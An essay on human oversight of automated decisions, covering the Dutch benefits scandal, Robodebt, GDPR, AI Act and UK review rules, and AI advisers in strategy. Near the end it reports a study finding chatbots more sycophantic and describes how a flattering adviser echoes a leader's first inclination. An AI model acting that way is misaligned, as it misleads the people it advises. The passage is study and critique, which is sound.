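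One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. The department's director said that not being Dutch raised the score, but that only a combination of indicators could make it high. Dual nationality, which news reports often mention, was not an indicator, although the department unlawfully kept data on it and its fraud investigators requested that data.

A high score could delay a payment and usually meant the applicant had to send in documents, but it did not establish fraud. The worst harm came from the rules that applied once an official found something wrong. *Designing for Responsibility* (Sattlegger, Van Den Hoven and Bharosa, 2022) describes an all-or-nothing approach in which families had to repay up to five years of benefits over a missing signature or incomplete information. The department automatically applied the label "deliberate intent or gross negligence" to anyone who owed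 more than €3,000, and they lost the right to pay in instalments. Between 2012 and 2019 it labelled 25,000 to 35,000 people this way, and 94% of those judgements were wrong. Some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and some lost custody of their children.

The data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, concluded that using nationality in the model was unlawful, because the department could have managed with less intrusive data, and discriminatory, because the unequal treatment was out of proportion to its purpose. It later fined the finance minister €2.75 million for this and other violations. A parliamentary inquiry found institutional bias and concluded that the authorities had hidden information or misled parliament, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned over the affair.

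According to Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, the odds that the model would select a person of foreign descent were 8.39 times the odds for other people in 2014 and 5.74 times in 2018. These ratios don't isolate the effect of the nationality indicator, because the model also used income and family status, which can differ between groups. Removing nationality would therefore not necessarily have made the odds equal.

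### Duties without the means to fulfil them

Sattlegger and colleagues wanted to know what each group should have done and whether it was able to do it. They coded government reports and independent inquiries using categories set in advance. Five of these were duties, mostly adapted from the philosopher Robert Goodin: to get a task done, to do no harm in the process, to keep checking that the process works, to supervise others, and to secure the conditions for responsible work (van den Hoven's meta-task responsibility). The other categories were what a person needs to fulfil these duties: moral understanding, freedom to act, and knowledge of the consequences.

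The designers were civil servants and data specialists inside the benefits department. Sattlegger and colleagues conclude that the designers violated their duty to do no harm by deliberately including nationality in the model. They also neglected their duty to keep checking, because they built it to adjust its own indicators and weights without enough human oversight.

The officials who checked the selected files had no say in whether to open an investigation and no information about why the model had selected a family. Some objected, and one manager recorded "resistance" from staff who saw the harm and felt unable to help. But the department's legal advice was that it was merely implementing existing law, and management left the concerns unresolved. Managers had a duty to make sure officials could judge each file independently of the score, yet Sattlegger and colleagues found no indication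 that anyone had evaluated the model and redesigned it accordingly.

Ministers added to the pressure by arguing that the department should "operate like a machine" and that exceptions would get in the way. The Ministry of Social Affairs pressed the tax authorities to fund enforcement out of repayments and fines, while the cabinet cut their budget. Sattlegger and colleagues suggest that this gave the authorities an incentive to recover as much as possible.

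Sattlegger and colleagues conclude overall that it would be unfair and ineffective to hold the designers, officials or applicants morally responsible for failing in duties they lacked the means to fulfil. This is hard to reconcile with their finding about nationality, since designers who deliberately add an indicator have at least some freedom and knowledge. They also acknowledge that their documents made it hard to distinguish between individuals, so they assigned duties to whole departments, although they believe that only individual people can be morally responsible.

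### Narrow embeddedness

In his 1998 chapter, van den Hoven called the position of an official who works with such a system "narrow embeddedness". She depends on the system for the beliefs she acts on and has no independent means of questioning them. If the software marks a family as high risk and she suspects a mistake, she can give her manager only a hunch as her reason for ignoring the warning, because she cannot inspect the calculation and has no other source of information. She lacks what van den Hoven calls "system independent reasons" for disagreeing. He concludes that she cannot morally justify departing from the system at the moment of decision, even if her hunch is right.

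This is worse than automation bias, because training may help someone who has grounds for doubt but fails to use them. A narrowly embedded official has no such grounds, so if she is conscientious, she will defer.

Van den Hoven's remedy, as for the airline pilots, is for staff to inquire into the system before the work starts. Their effort should be proportional to the damage that a wrong output could reasonably be expected to cause. Sattlegger and colleagues found no record that the Dutch department had given its staff a chance to do this.

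They describe the Dutch officials as narrowly embedded. This fits the selection of files, since an official could not tell why the model had picked a particular family. It fits the decision about entitlement less well. According to the data protection authority, officials could check the applicant's data, phone her, ask for evidence or invite her to the counter. These checks could give them grounds that did not depend on the system for concluding that an application was correct. Sattlegger and colleagues believe that the score still influenced the officials' judgement, which is plausible, but they have no direct evidence. Where an official could see that a family had made an innocent mistake, the obstacle was more likely the all-or-nothing rule than a lack of information.

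### Which reasons did the Dutch system track?

Sattlegger and colleagues do not apply the tracking and tracing conditions to the case, but their findings and the authority's are detailed enough for others to do so.

Under Dutch law, a foreign parent's entitlement depends on lawful residence, and citizens of other EU countries qualify if they have registered with a Dutch municipality. The model had no indicator for either fact. If two applications had differed only in that one parent was Dutch and the other was a Belgian registered in Rotterdam, the law would have given both the same benefit, but the model would have given the Belgian a higher risk score. An irrelevant change would have altered the result, as the name of the drawing firm did in the permit example.

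Equal treatment was relevant to how the model selected files, because a selected family could wait longer for its money and faced harsh rules if an official found a mistake. A defender of the model could reply that it only allocated staff time and did not decide entitlement, so anything that predicts errors was relevant. The director said that the model was meant to benefit parents by catching mistakes early and sparing them large repayments later. This is a reasonable aim, and a system for choosing files need not consider every fact that matters to the final decision, but neither point removes the consequences of being selected.

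The department dropped the nationality indicator in October 2018 because a new round of training showed that it no longer helped to predict errors. The tax administration explained that better public information and an improved application form had reduced the number of incorrect applications. The updating process tested indicators for predictive value but not for fairness, so it would have kept nationality if it had remained a good predictor, however unfair its use was.

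The label for intent or gross negligence tracked even less, because it was supposed to describe a person's state of mind but depended on the amount owed. A parent who owed €3,100 because of an honest mistake would automatically receive the label, while a fraudster who owed €2,900 would not. The label involved no machine learning, so even a perfectly transparent risk model would not have fixed this failure.

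The system as a whole tracked the political demand to recover money much better than it tracked the statute or fairness to applicants. It did not even track fraud well, since 94% of the labels were wrong. It is disputed how far the statute itself was to blame. The department's lawyers thought the department was only applying the law, but an official advisory committee later concluded that it had deliberately sought out and crossed the limits of enforcement. If the relevant reasons are those of the ministers, the system may have passed part of the tracking condition, like the weapon in the unlawful attack, but it fails if they include the reasons that a public office owes to every applicant.

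### Was there anyone to trace it to?

Tracing requires at least one person who understood the model and accepted responsibility for its effects. The officials who objected came closest to accepting responsibility, but they could not see how the model worked. The designers were the most likely to understand it. Sattlegger and colleagues call the model a black box, and it was one for the officials, but the department was able to give the data protection authority eight scorecards, dating from March 2016 to April 2019, that listed the indicators and their points. Anyone who read the May 2018 scorecard could see that nationality counted toward the score. The model was opaque at least partly because of a decision about who received the scorecard, which the department could have changed without any advance in explainable AI.

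Few people higher up seem to have understood the model, or else they were unwilling to share what they knew. In July 2017 the tax administration told the authority that it did not use nationality to select applicants for extra supervision. In April 2019 the department's director admitted that its earlier statements had been incorrect or incomplete. The department had not documented the model's training before March 2016, so investigators could not confirm from the records which indicators the model used in its first years.

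The case thus resembles that of the weapon whose programmers understand its limits while its commanders accept responsibility, except that the Dutch managers did not clearly do either. This conclusion is tentative because the documents don't show what individual designers thought about the families. One of them may well have understood the model and worried about its effects, in which case someone with no power to change anything might have formally met the tracing condition.

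### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a useful comparison because its central rule required no machine learning. The scheme was meant to help recover overpaid welfare benefits, and was part of a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. It began with pilots in 2015, went fully online in September 2016 and ran in various forms until 2019. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces much of the official inquiry's overview, describes how it worked.

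The department compared the yearly income employers had reported to the tax office with the income recipients had declared. If the figures differed, it asked the recipient to explain online. If the recipient did not reply, or only confirmed the yearly figure, the system spread that income evenly over the period and recalculated the benefit. But the law based entitlement on what a person had earned in each fortnight.

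An example with invented numbers shows the effect. A woman earns $1,600 a fortnight for half the year and claims no benefit. She then loses her job, and for the other 13 fortnights she earns nothing and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above $100.

| | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight while on benefit | $0 | $20,800 ÷ 26 = $800 |
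| Correct benefit per fortnight | $500 | $500 − 0.5 × ($800 − $100) = $150 |
| Overpayment across 13 fortnights | $0 | 13 × $350 = $4,550 |

She owes nothing, but the scheme would demand $4,550 and could add a 10% penalty. To disprove the debt, she might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for only six months.

Averaging fails the tracking test because the averaged debt would stay the same if the same yearly income had fallen in different fortnights, even though the correct debt would change. The department's own analysis in 2014, before the scheme began, found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). In the same year, government lawyers warned that averaging might not be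 consistent with the legislation.

Opacity therefore cannot fully explain such failures. The debt notices did not explain the calculation to recipients, but the people in charge could understand the rule. The absence of humans does not fully explain the failures either. According to a passage of the commission's report quoted in CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*, "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm. That is true if the human element means the earlier procedure, in which officers examined the file, contacted the recipient and obtained payment details from employers. But in 2015 staff raised averaged debts by hand, and from early 2017 the department again required a manual step before it averaged anyone's income. The debts were still unlawful. The officers who took that step could protect recipients no better than the man who presses a button whenever a light goes on.

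More surprisingly, the tracing condition was arguably met, and the scheme still continued for years. On the commission's findings, some people understood the system and also knew that others could rightly blame them. The commission found that senior officials knew that averaging was intended, and that the proposal to the cabinet did not explicitly mention it and falsely promised no change in how the department calculated overpayments. It also found that two departments had deceived the ombudsman investigating the scheme. It inferred that executives did not want an independent legal opinion, because it would probably confirm that averaging was unlawful and they would suffer professionally.

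Unlike the programmers in the weapon example, these executives apparently saw the danger to themselves, which gave them a motive to conceal the problem instead of stopping it. Tracing requires people to be aware that they could be blamed, but that awareness is not enough to prevent harm. In Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's terms, there was little or no culpability gap but an active responsibility gap, because people who could have prevented harm lacked the motivation to do so. As with the unlawful attack, we can use the account to identify who is to blame, but not to restrain them.

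### How administration differs from a weapon

Tracking is easier to test in public administration than in war. Officials work mostly from statutes, which they may not replace with their own policies, so testers can derive cases from the wording of the law. Commanders have to interpret the laws of war in circumstances that nobody could foresee in detail. Testers of the Australian government's income averaging could have distributed one yearly income differently across the fortnights and seen within an afternoon that the resulting debts were wrong. If the government wanted to average incomes, it could legitimately have asked parliament to change the statute, although the commission remarked that it would certainly have met opposition there.

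But legislators cannot foresee every case, and they often leave officials some discretion to respond to unusual facts. *Human Control and Discretion in AI-driven Decision-making in Government* points out that officials with discretion may treat similar people differently. That is a reason to supervise discretion and require explanations, but not to abolish it. If a mother forgets one signature while her child is in hospital and nobody may take that into account, it cannot affect the outcome, so the system does not track it. The Dutch ministers who regarded exceptions as faults in the system were in effect asking for one that would fail the tracking condition in every case legislators had not foreseen.

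Responsibility in an office is also spread across many more people. Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe (2025), in *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, examined the Dutch scandal with methods that engineers use to analyse accidents. They found that several divisions could enter and change warnings in one central database, each by its own standards, so caseworkers could not tell who had recorded a warning or why. Elsewhere in the system, officials used a box marked "1x1" to show that a person needed further assessment. Staff at the debt collection centre had been misinformed and took it to mean proven fraud, so they refused personal payment plans. Families would still have suffered even if each group had followed its own instructions conscientiously.

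Enbergs and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that could reinforce the tax administration's existing suspicions. The administration kept a monitoring list of people it suspected of fraud or gross negligence, who stayed on it for an average of 4.8 years. Risk models flagged new information about anyone on the list, and officials then examined it. Until 2019, the administration also used data from the list to train and test those models. A model trained on such data partly learns whom officials have suspected before, so if it flags the same people, that is poor evidence that the suspicion is correct.

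Finally, administrative harm consists of many small decisions, none of which looks like a disaster on its own, whereas a missile that hits a school is news the same day. Robodebt sent out about 20,000 notices a week, roughly the number of files that officers had previously reviewed in a year. The government eventually refunded A$746 million to some 381,000 people. The average refund was about A$1,960, a lot of money for someone on benefits but often too little to justify a long legal fight. The government also cancelled A$1.75 billion in unpaid debts.

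Some recipients did appeal, and tribunal members ruled in a number of cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department corrected those cases but kept using the method on everyone else. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, so other recipients could not easily learn of them. To meet the tracking condition, a public agency needs a way for evidence from individual cases to change the rule. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended several, including a system for bringing significant tribunal decisions to senior officials, publication of those decisions, and better ways for frontline staff to report problems. Better reporting might have helped Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who warned her superiors in early 2016 and wrote a year later to the head of the department, who the commission found had failed to engage with her concerns.

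Scale also changes what van den Hoven's proportional inquiry requires. An official considering a single file may reasonably spend ten minutes on it, but the agency is adopting a rule for hundreds of thousands of files and should spend as much on testing as the combined potential harm across those files would justify. No individual official can carry out an inquiry of that size, so the duty falls on the people who decide to introduce the system.

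### From risk scores to AI agents

Both governments still face the problem. According to NL Times, the Dutch State Commission against Discrimination and Racism, created partly because of the benefits scandal, recommended in May 2026 that data-driven profiling in fraud and crime enforcement be halted until safeguards are in place. In Australia, an opinion article in The New Daily (2026) criticises automated assessments that help determine what support vulnerable people receive. If someone challenges a result, the reviewer can reportedly only order another assessment, after which the system decides again. Such a reviewer may have excellent system-independent reasons for disagreeing but lack the authority to act on them, which is a different problem from narrow embeddedness, where an official lacks such reasons in the first place.

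The Australian tool automates one step. An AI agent could handle a whole case by reading the file, writing to the applicant, requesting missing documents, applying the rules and drafting the decision. This could improve tracking in some ways. Robodebt's designers left the compliance division's telephone number off their letters because conversations with staff cost money. An agent could contact every recipient, ask which weeks they had worked and calculate the debt from their answers. A scorecard with fixed indicators would miss the mother's explanation about the hospital. An agent could notice it and either take it into account or pass the case to someone with discretion.

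The same agent could leave the official with less direct access to the case than officials had under the Dutch model, when they could at least open the application and speak to the parent. If an agent conducts the correspondence and summarises it, the official who signs the decision sees evidence that the agent has selected. If the agent misunderstands the applicant's answer, its summary, reasoning and draft decision may all agree, and the official will find nothing in the file to contradict them. A department could reduce this risk by keeping the original correspondence, having staff handle a random sample of cases from the beginning without the agent's summary, and comparing the results. The sample would also keep some officials practised enough to recognise a bad decision.

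Tracing would still depend on whether someone acts on the comparison. Robodebt's administrators had a similar comparison in 2014, which showed that the automated method was nearly always wrong. Whoever receives the results therefore needs the authority to suspend the agent and a budget that does not depend on the money the agent recovers.

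## Do laws on human review require tracking and tracing?

Lawmakers have responded to automated decisions mainly by requiring a human to take part in them. To secure tracing, a law would also have to ensure that somebody understands the system and accepts responsibility for its effects. It would have to require tests of what the decisions respond to in order to secure tracking. Giving someone the power to change an outcome helps with both, because that person can correct the machine and may fairly be held responsible for failing to do so.

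### Article 22 and the credit score

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that legislation authorises. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still give their own view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

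In joint guidelines quoted in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), Europe's data protection authorities state that organisations cannot escape Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". Having an employee sign whatever the computer produces is therefore not enough. The reviewer must have the competence and authority to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

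The EU's Court of Justice went further in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. Banks use the score when they decide on applications. According to a Dutch government letter published by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2025), the court ruled that Article 22 applies if the decision on an application depends mainly on an automatically generated probability, even though a human takes the final decision.

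Applying this ruling means asking whether the bank would have decided differently if only the score had been different. Tests of tracking use conditionals of the same form, but this one tests only how far the decision depends on the score, not whether the score depends on the right facts. Article 22 would cover a bank that relied entirely on a score, even an excellent one, but not a bank employee who ignored the score and judged applicants by their handwriting.

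### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to assess who is eligible for benefits. Article 14 requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As Crick (2026) summarises it in *Human rights in the loop*, this means that overseers should be aware of the system's limitations and of automation bias, and where appropriate should be able to disregard, override or stop its output.

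Public agencies do not have to comply with Article 14 yet. The rules for most high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in July the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation described in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. Benefit systems are listed in the Act's Annex III. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for the rules on Annex III systems.

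Article 14 covers the first half of the tracing condition well, because it requires overseers to be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, but it does not make them answerable for the outcome. Another article requires providers to test high-risk systems before sale against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance. These thresholds resemble those for tracking, but the Act does not specify which facts a benefits system must respond to or how reliably it must do so.

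### Britain's new articles

Britain at first kept Article 22 almost unchanged after leaving the EU, as the old text in Fieldfisher's *Article 22 GDPR* shows. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, calls this a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

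Under the new articles, an organisation may make most significant decisions without human involvement, though stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The organisation must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards apply only if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act does not define "meaningful", but it requires anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful to consider how far profiling produced the decision.

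If both houses of Parliament approve, ministers can fill this gap by specifying in regulations which kinds of cases do or do not count as meaningful human involvement. A future government could therefore classify a quick signature as meaningful. That would change which safeguards apply, but it would not give the signer any more knowledge of the case.

The same Act sets an even lower standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity "to accept, reject or influence the decision". The man who presses a button whenever a light goes on has that opportunity, because he could refuse to press it.

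LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by a London public technology office and a law firm, points out that human review has two roles in British law. It helps determine whether a decision is "solely automated", and organisations must also carry it out to comply with data protection law. This can create a perverse incentive, because an agency that adds a meaningful reviewer no longer owes applicants the right to contest the decision under Article 22C, although other laws may still give them one. Tracking requires both meaningful review and a right to contest, because an applicant who contests a decision may bring in facts that neither the software nor the reviewer had.

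### The Dutch guidance

The Dutch data protection authority, which had investigated the childcare benefits scandal, gives the most detailed account of what a reviewer needs. It published draft guidance for consultation in March 2025, and the final version was available by the end of July, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025). The guidance is advice on how to apply the GDPR, not a law. The *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025) records that several respondents asked for clarity about the draft's legal status.

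Under the draft, reviewers should have at least a general understanding of how the algorithm reaches its results. They should also know how often it makes mistakes, have enough time for each case, and be able to use information that the algorithm lacks. They need permission to overrule it and must feel free to do so. In Poland, staff at public employment offices were informed in a handbook that the system recorded every change they made. They rarely overruled its classifications of unemployed people because they feared being punished if their own judgment proved wrong.

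The authority also suggests ways to test reviewers. An organisation can ask them to decide some cases before they see the algorithm's output, or mix randomly chosen people in with those the algorithm has selected. It can also plant misleading data or false outputs and check whether the reviewers notice. The simplest measure is how often reviewers reject the algorithm's result, but the authority recommends this only as a starting point.

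Suppose, for example, that an algorithm decides 10,000 files and gets 500 wrong. Reviewers overrule it in 200 files, which looks like active supervision. If they are right in 150 of these and wrong in 50, they correct 30% of the algorithm's errors and add 50 of their own, leaving 400 wrong decisions. If they are right in only half of the 200, 500 wrong decisions remain, the same number as without review. Distinguishing these two cases requires planted errors or independent checks.

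### Closer to tracing than to tracking

The table shows what each set of rules requires of the reviewer, and who has the duty if the reviewer does not:

| | Understand the system? | Be able to change the outcome? | Answer for it? | Test what the system responds to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Not in the article, but the guidelines require competence | Yes, under the guidelines | The organisation answers | No |
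| AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, including its limitations | Yes, where appropriate | Not covered | No, but providers must test under another article |
| UK, Articles 22A–22D | Not stated | Not stated, but people can contest fully automated decisions | The organisation answers | No |
| Dutch guidance | Yes, in general terms | Yes, in practice as well as on paper | The organisation answers, not the reviewer alone | Partly |

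These rules mostly concern the person, including what they know and may do, so they are closer to tracing than to tracking. None requires an agency to change one fact in a file and check whether the decision changes as it should. The Dutch guidance comes closest. Its sample questions for training reviewers include how the algorithm's output changes "if certain variables change", and planted errors test whether the office as a whole responds to the facts.

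This is probably because these laws cover every kind of decision, from loans to visas, so legislators could not list the facts that should matter in each, as they do in a statute on a particular benefit. Discrimination law is a partial exception because it names characteristics, such as ethnicity, that should hardly ever affect any decision.

Dutch regulators have used that exception. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised that public bodies may select people for checks by algorithm without specific legislation, but only if they investigate and address the risk of discrimination beforehand and reassess it periodically. In August 2025 Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) asked the tax administration for a plan to meet these conditions. It also required that selection have no significant consequences for anyone until a human has meaningfully intervened. Checking for discrimination corresponds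 to only one of the two tests in the permit example, the one that changed the drawing firm's name.

The rules do not fully ensure tracing either, because they do not require one person to have both understanding and responsibility. The Dutch guidance says that a doctor, for example, may be unable to master both a specialised field and the algorithm, and suggests a team in which some members judge the cases and others evaluate the software. This is practical, but it could leave knowledge and responsibility with different people, as in the weapon example. Such a team needs a leader who knows what the technical members know about the algorithm's errors and is responsible for the decisions.

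In another respect, the law is stricter than tracing, which a well-informed designer can satisfy. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, recruitment guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, states that designing and configuring a scoring model is not enough to count as meaningful involvement in its scores. This makes sense for an individual right, because the designer never considered that particular applicant. But this rule can draw attention away from the people with the most influence over the outcome.

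Holding reviewers responsible can weaken tracking. If an official risks punishment for wrongly overruling the algorithm but not for wrongly following it, the safest course is always to follow it. The Dutch authority therefore wants organisations to check the quality of reviewers' work without punishing them for mistakes. An agency that disciplines reviewers for carelessness should at least treat carelessly following the algorithm as seriously as carelessly overruling it.

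### Can people do what the law expects?

Even a well-drafted duty fails if people cannot perform it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, official guidance and the manuals for some controversial American risk assessments. Twenty of them, including the GDPR, restricted "solely" automated decisions, the least demanding of the three approaches Green identified.

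Green found two flaws in policies that require human oversight. First, the vast majority of research suggested that people cannot reliably perform the oversight expected of them. Second, as a result, the policies made faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift the blame for harm onto junior staff. In terms of tracing, such a policy designates a person to blame without giving that person the understanding that would make the blame fair.

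He does not propose to abolish human oversight or ban algorithms. He wants "institutional oversight", which works in two stages:

1. An agency justifies in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that it improves human decisions and that any planned human oversight works.
2. The public reviews the justification, and the agency may not use the algorithm until it has received democratic approval.

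The first stage would bring the law closer to requiring tracking, since the agency would have to show how people and software perform together. The second would help with tracing, because the people who chose the system would have to defend it before anyone was harmed. The weakness is that agencies write their own justifications. The officials behind Robodebt left income averaging out of their proposal to the cabinet, and might have left it out of a public document too. Independent testers with access to the system would make such an omission much harder.

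Later findings mostly support Green's concern. According to the Dutch tax administration (Belastingdienst), the data protection authority found that meaningful human intervention was sometimes missing after algorithms selected people, or that the administration could not yet demonstrate it. The authority also found no structural, periodic investigation into possible discrimination. These findings came years after the benefits scandal, in a country with unusually detailed guidance. They suggest that requiring human review does little unless someone checks compliance.

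In September 2026, the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reached a similar conclusion in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. It found that the mere presence of a human in the loop "is not enough to constitute ...". Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, explains that the committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form a view not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick adds that they need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

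The committee also objected that large technology companies can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, though these organisations are often less able to identify the risks. It wants responsibility to lie with those best placed to prevent harm. Van den Hoven reasoned similarly about vendors that close their software to inspection. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI law* (Rijo, 2026) counts 20 recommendations, including a dedicated AI bill, an independent regulator, prior approval for high-risk systems and a duty to disclose when an organisation uses AI in ways that significantly affect people.

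The government had until 14 November 2026 to respond. It missed the deadline, according to Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), which campaigners published on 1 December. In September the AI minister, Narayan (2026), had written to a different committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", without committing to any.

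### The case for requiring review

Green's evidence is about how well people oversee algorithms, but catching errors is only one reason to involve people. Crick cites work by Rebecca Crootof and colleagues, who found that people may also be involved to justify decisions, be accountable, slow the process down or deal with those affected. A benefits officer who rarely improves on the algorithm's accuracy may still be the only person to whom a claimant can explain what happened.

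Reviewers can also respond to facts that the software never receives. The Dutch guidance lists as examples a misplaced comma that makes an amount look fraudulent, an address left blank because it is protected, and an employee who clocked in late after a dentist's appointment. Checking such cases improves tracking only if the review covers the people who might suffer from a mistake. The British regulator insists that employers who rely on human involvement apply it to every candidate, not just high scorers, because otherwise the software alone rejects the rest.

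Review duties also apply immediately to any new system, whereas good tests take time and tend to miss what their designers did not think of. But human reviewers have biases too, and some distrust an algorithm even when it is more accurate than they are. So a law that requires review should also require agencies to measure how well it works, for instance by planting errors and publishing how many the reviewers catch. Legislators could impose that duty without listing the facts relevant to every decision, because each agency would take them from the statute it administers.

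## Can leaders control a strategy that AI helped to form?

A benefits office can check its software's decisions against a statute, but a leader who uses AI to form a strategy has no such standard, because part of the task is to decide what the strategy is for. Suppose a hostile power blockades an ally's ports, and a president wants to keep her promise to the ally, avoid a war, protect trade and discourage the next blockade. These aims conflict, and she may not know how much each matters to her until she sees what she would have to give up for it. By the time a naval officer has to decide whether a particular ship is a legitimate target, someone has usually settled how to weigh these aims.

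*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) lists three ways language models might support strategic decisions: summarising documents, predicting an adversary's moves and recommending actions. A president who relied on one system for all three would reason mostly from material it supplied.

### When the reasons follow the system

A system could seem to meet the tracking condition simply by being persuasive. Suppose the president comes to favour whatever it recommends. Let A(X) mean that it recommends option X, and R(X) that her reasons favour X. On exactly the same facts, both of these would then hold:

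- If the system recommended a naval convoy, her reasons would favour a convoy: A(convoy) □→ R(convoy)
- If it recommended negotiation, her reasons would favour negotiation: A(negotiation) □→ R(negotiation)

The recommendations would match her reasons perfectly, but only because they had shaped those reasons. Similarly, a thermometer that heated the room to match its reading would always agree with the temperature without tracking it.

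If tracking concerns normative reasons, as Veluwenkamp argues, part of the problem disappears, because an adviser cannot change the facts that count for or against an option. If the hostile power would answer a convoy with war, that counts against sending one whatever the president believes. But in strategy the facts often leave several defensible options open (reasons underdetermination). The president should then choose according to their own priorities, which the adviser may have shaped.

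### Where ordinary advice ends

Leaders have always taken advice, and good advice sometimes changes their minds. Guidance control allows this but excludes brainwashing. A president who changes her plan after learning a new fact is responding to reasons, and the decision is still her own.

Much of an AI adviser's influence would fall between these cases. An old trick of officials is to offer a minister three options, two of them obviously unacceptable. The official tells no lies and the minister weighs the options sensibly, but the official has in effect made the decision. Two tests help to sort such cases:

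- Would the advice have been different if the facts or the leader's aims had been different?
- If the advice had been bad, could the leader have found out and decided otherwise?

The official fails the first test if he would have steered the minister to his favourite option in any case. Whether a leader passes the second depends on her other sources. A president with an independent intelligence service and a quarrelsome cabinet could probably discover bad advice. But if the intelligence summary, the foreign ministry's forecast and the generals' options all come from the same model, their agreement looks like independent confirmation but isn't. She is then in the same position as van den Hoven's narrowly embedded official. Advice plausibly stops being ordinary when a leader can no longer learn from any other source that her adviser is wrong.

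Ownership also matters. A president who knows that software drafted her options, and has seen how it behaves in exercises, can take responsibility for relying on it, just as the woman who tossed a coin could take responsibility for relying on the coin. She cannot take that responsibility if she believes that her staff wrote the options.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, after talking to another person, or without advice. They judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the three conditions. This is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that people can find advice convincing without changing their decisions. However, donors can consult their own values, whereas a president depends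 on others for information about a foreign navy.

The participants also found the chatbots more sycophantic. A sycophantic adviser bases its advice on the leader's first inclination instead of the facts, so she gets that inclination back with better arguments. It fails the first test because its advice would stay the same if the facts were different.

A government can run that test before it relies on a system. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a suitable design. In a board game, nine language models each advise a state called Alpha, the only side with nuclear weapons. The researchers give the models the same history of nine escalating rounds, ask only for the tenth move, and vary only the language of the question. Asking in Japanese rather than English is no reason for or against a nuclear strike, so any systematic difference in the advice would be a tracking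 failure. A government could also vary the president's stated aims, which should change the advice.

### Extending meaningful human control to advice

*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) argues that military decision-support systems need meaningful human control as much as autonomous weapons do. People remain free to accept, revise or reject the systems' recommendations, but this freedom means little if they have no time to use it. The paper describes two ways in which time becomes scarce.

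In nuclear early warning, time is inherently scarce, because a missile typically arrives less than 30 minutes after launch. Supporters of AI hope that it will recognise a launch sooner and so give leaders more time to think. Amoroso and colleagues doubt this, because somebody still has to check whether the alarm is real. Officers cannot tell from a system's average accuracy whether it is right this time. Machine-learning systems also make perceptual mistakes that people would easily avoid, and because the systems are opaque, finding out what set off an alarm is slow.

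A calculation with invented numbers shows why even an excellent system needs checking. Suppose it analyses sensor data once a minute and raises a false alarm once in a million analyses. There are 525,600 minutes in a year, so it will raise about one false alarm every two years. If a real attack happens once a century and the system always detects it, only about 2% of its alarms will be real.

AI gives leaders more time to decide only if it saves more minutes in detection than it adds in verification. If it reports a launch four minutes earlier but officers need six extra minutes to rule out an error, the president has two fewer minutes. A gain is possible but uncertain. Older systems also needed checking. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, recall that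 in 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated warning system falsely reported an American missile attack.

In the other scenario, superiors create the scarcity. It draws on reports by +972 Magazine and Local Call alleging that the Israeli military used software, including systems called Gospel and Lavender, to propose bombing targets in Gaza. Anonymous sources said that output had risen from 50 targets a year to 100 a day and that their superiors judged them by the number of targets they generated. One source reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing. Amoroso and colleagues argue that such pressure encourages automation bias. Like the Polish employment staff, operators may also fear blame for overriding the system.

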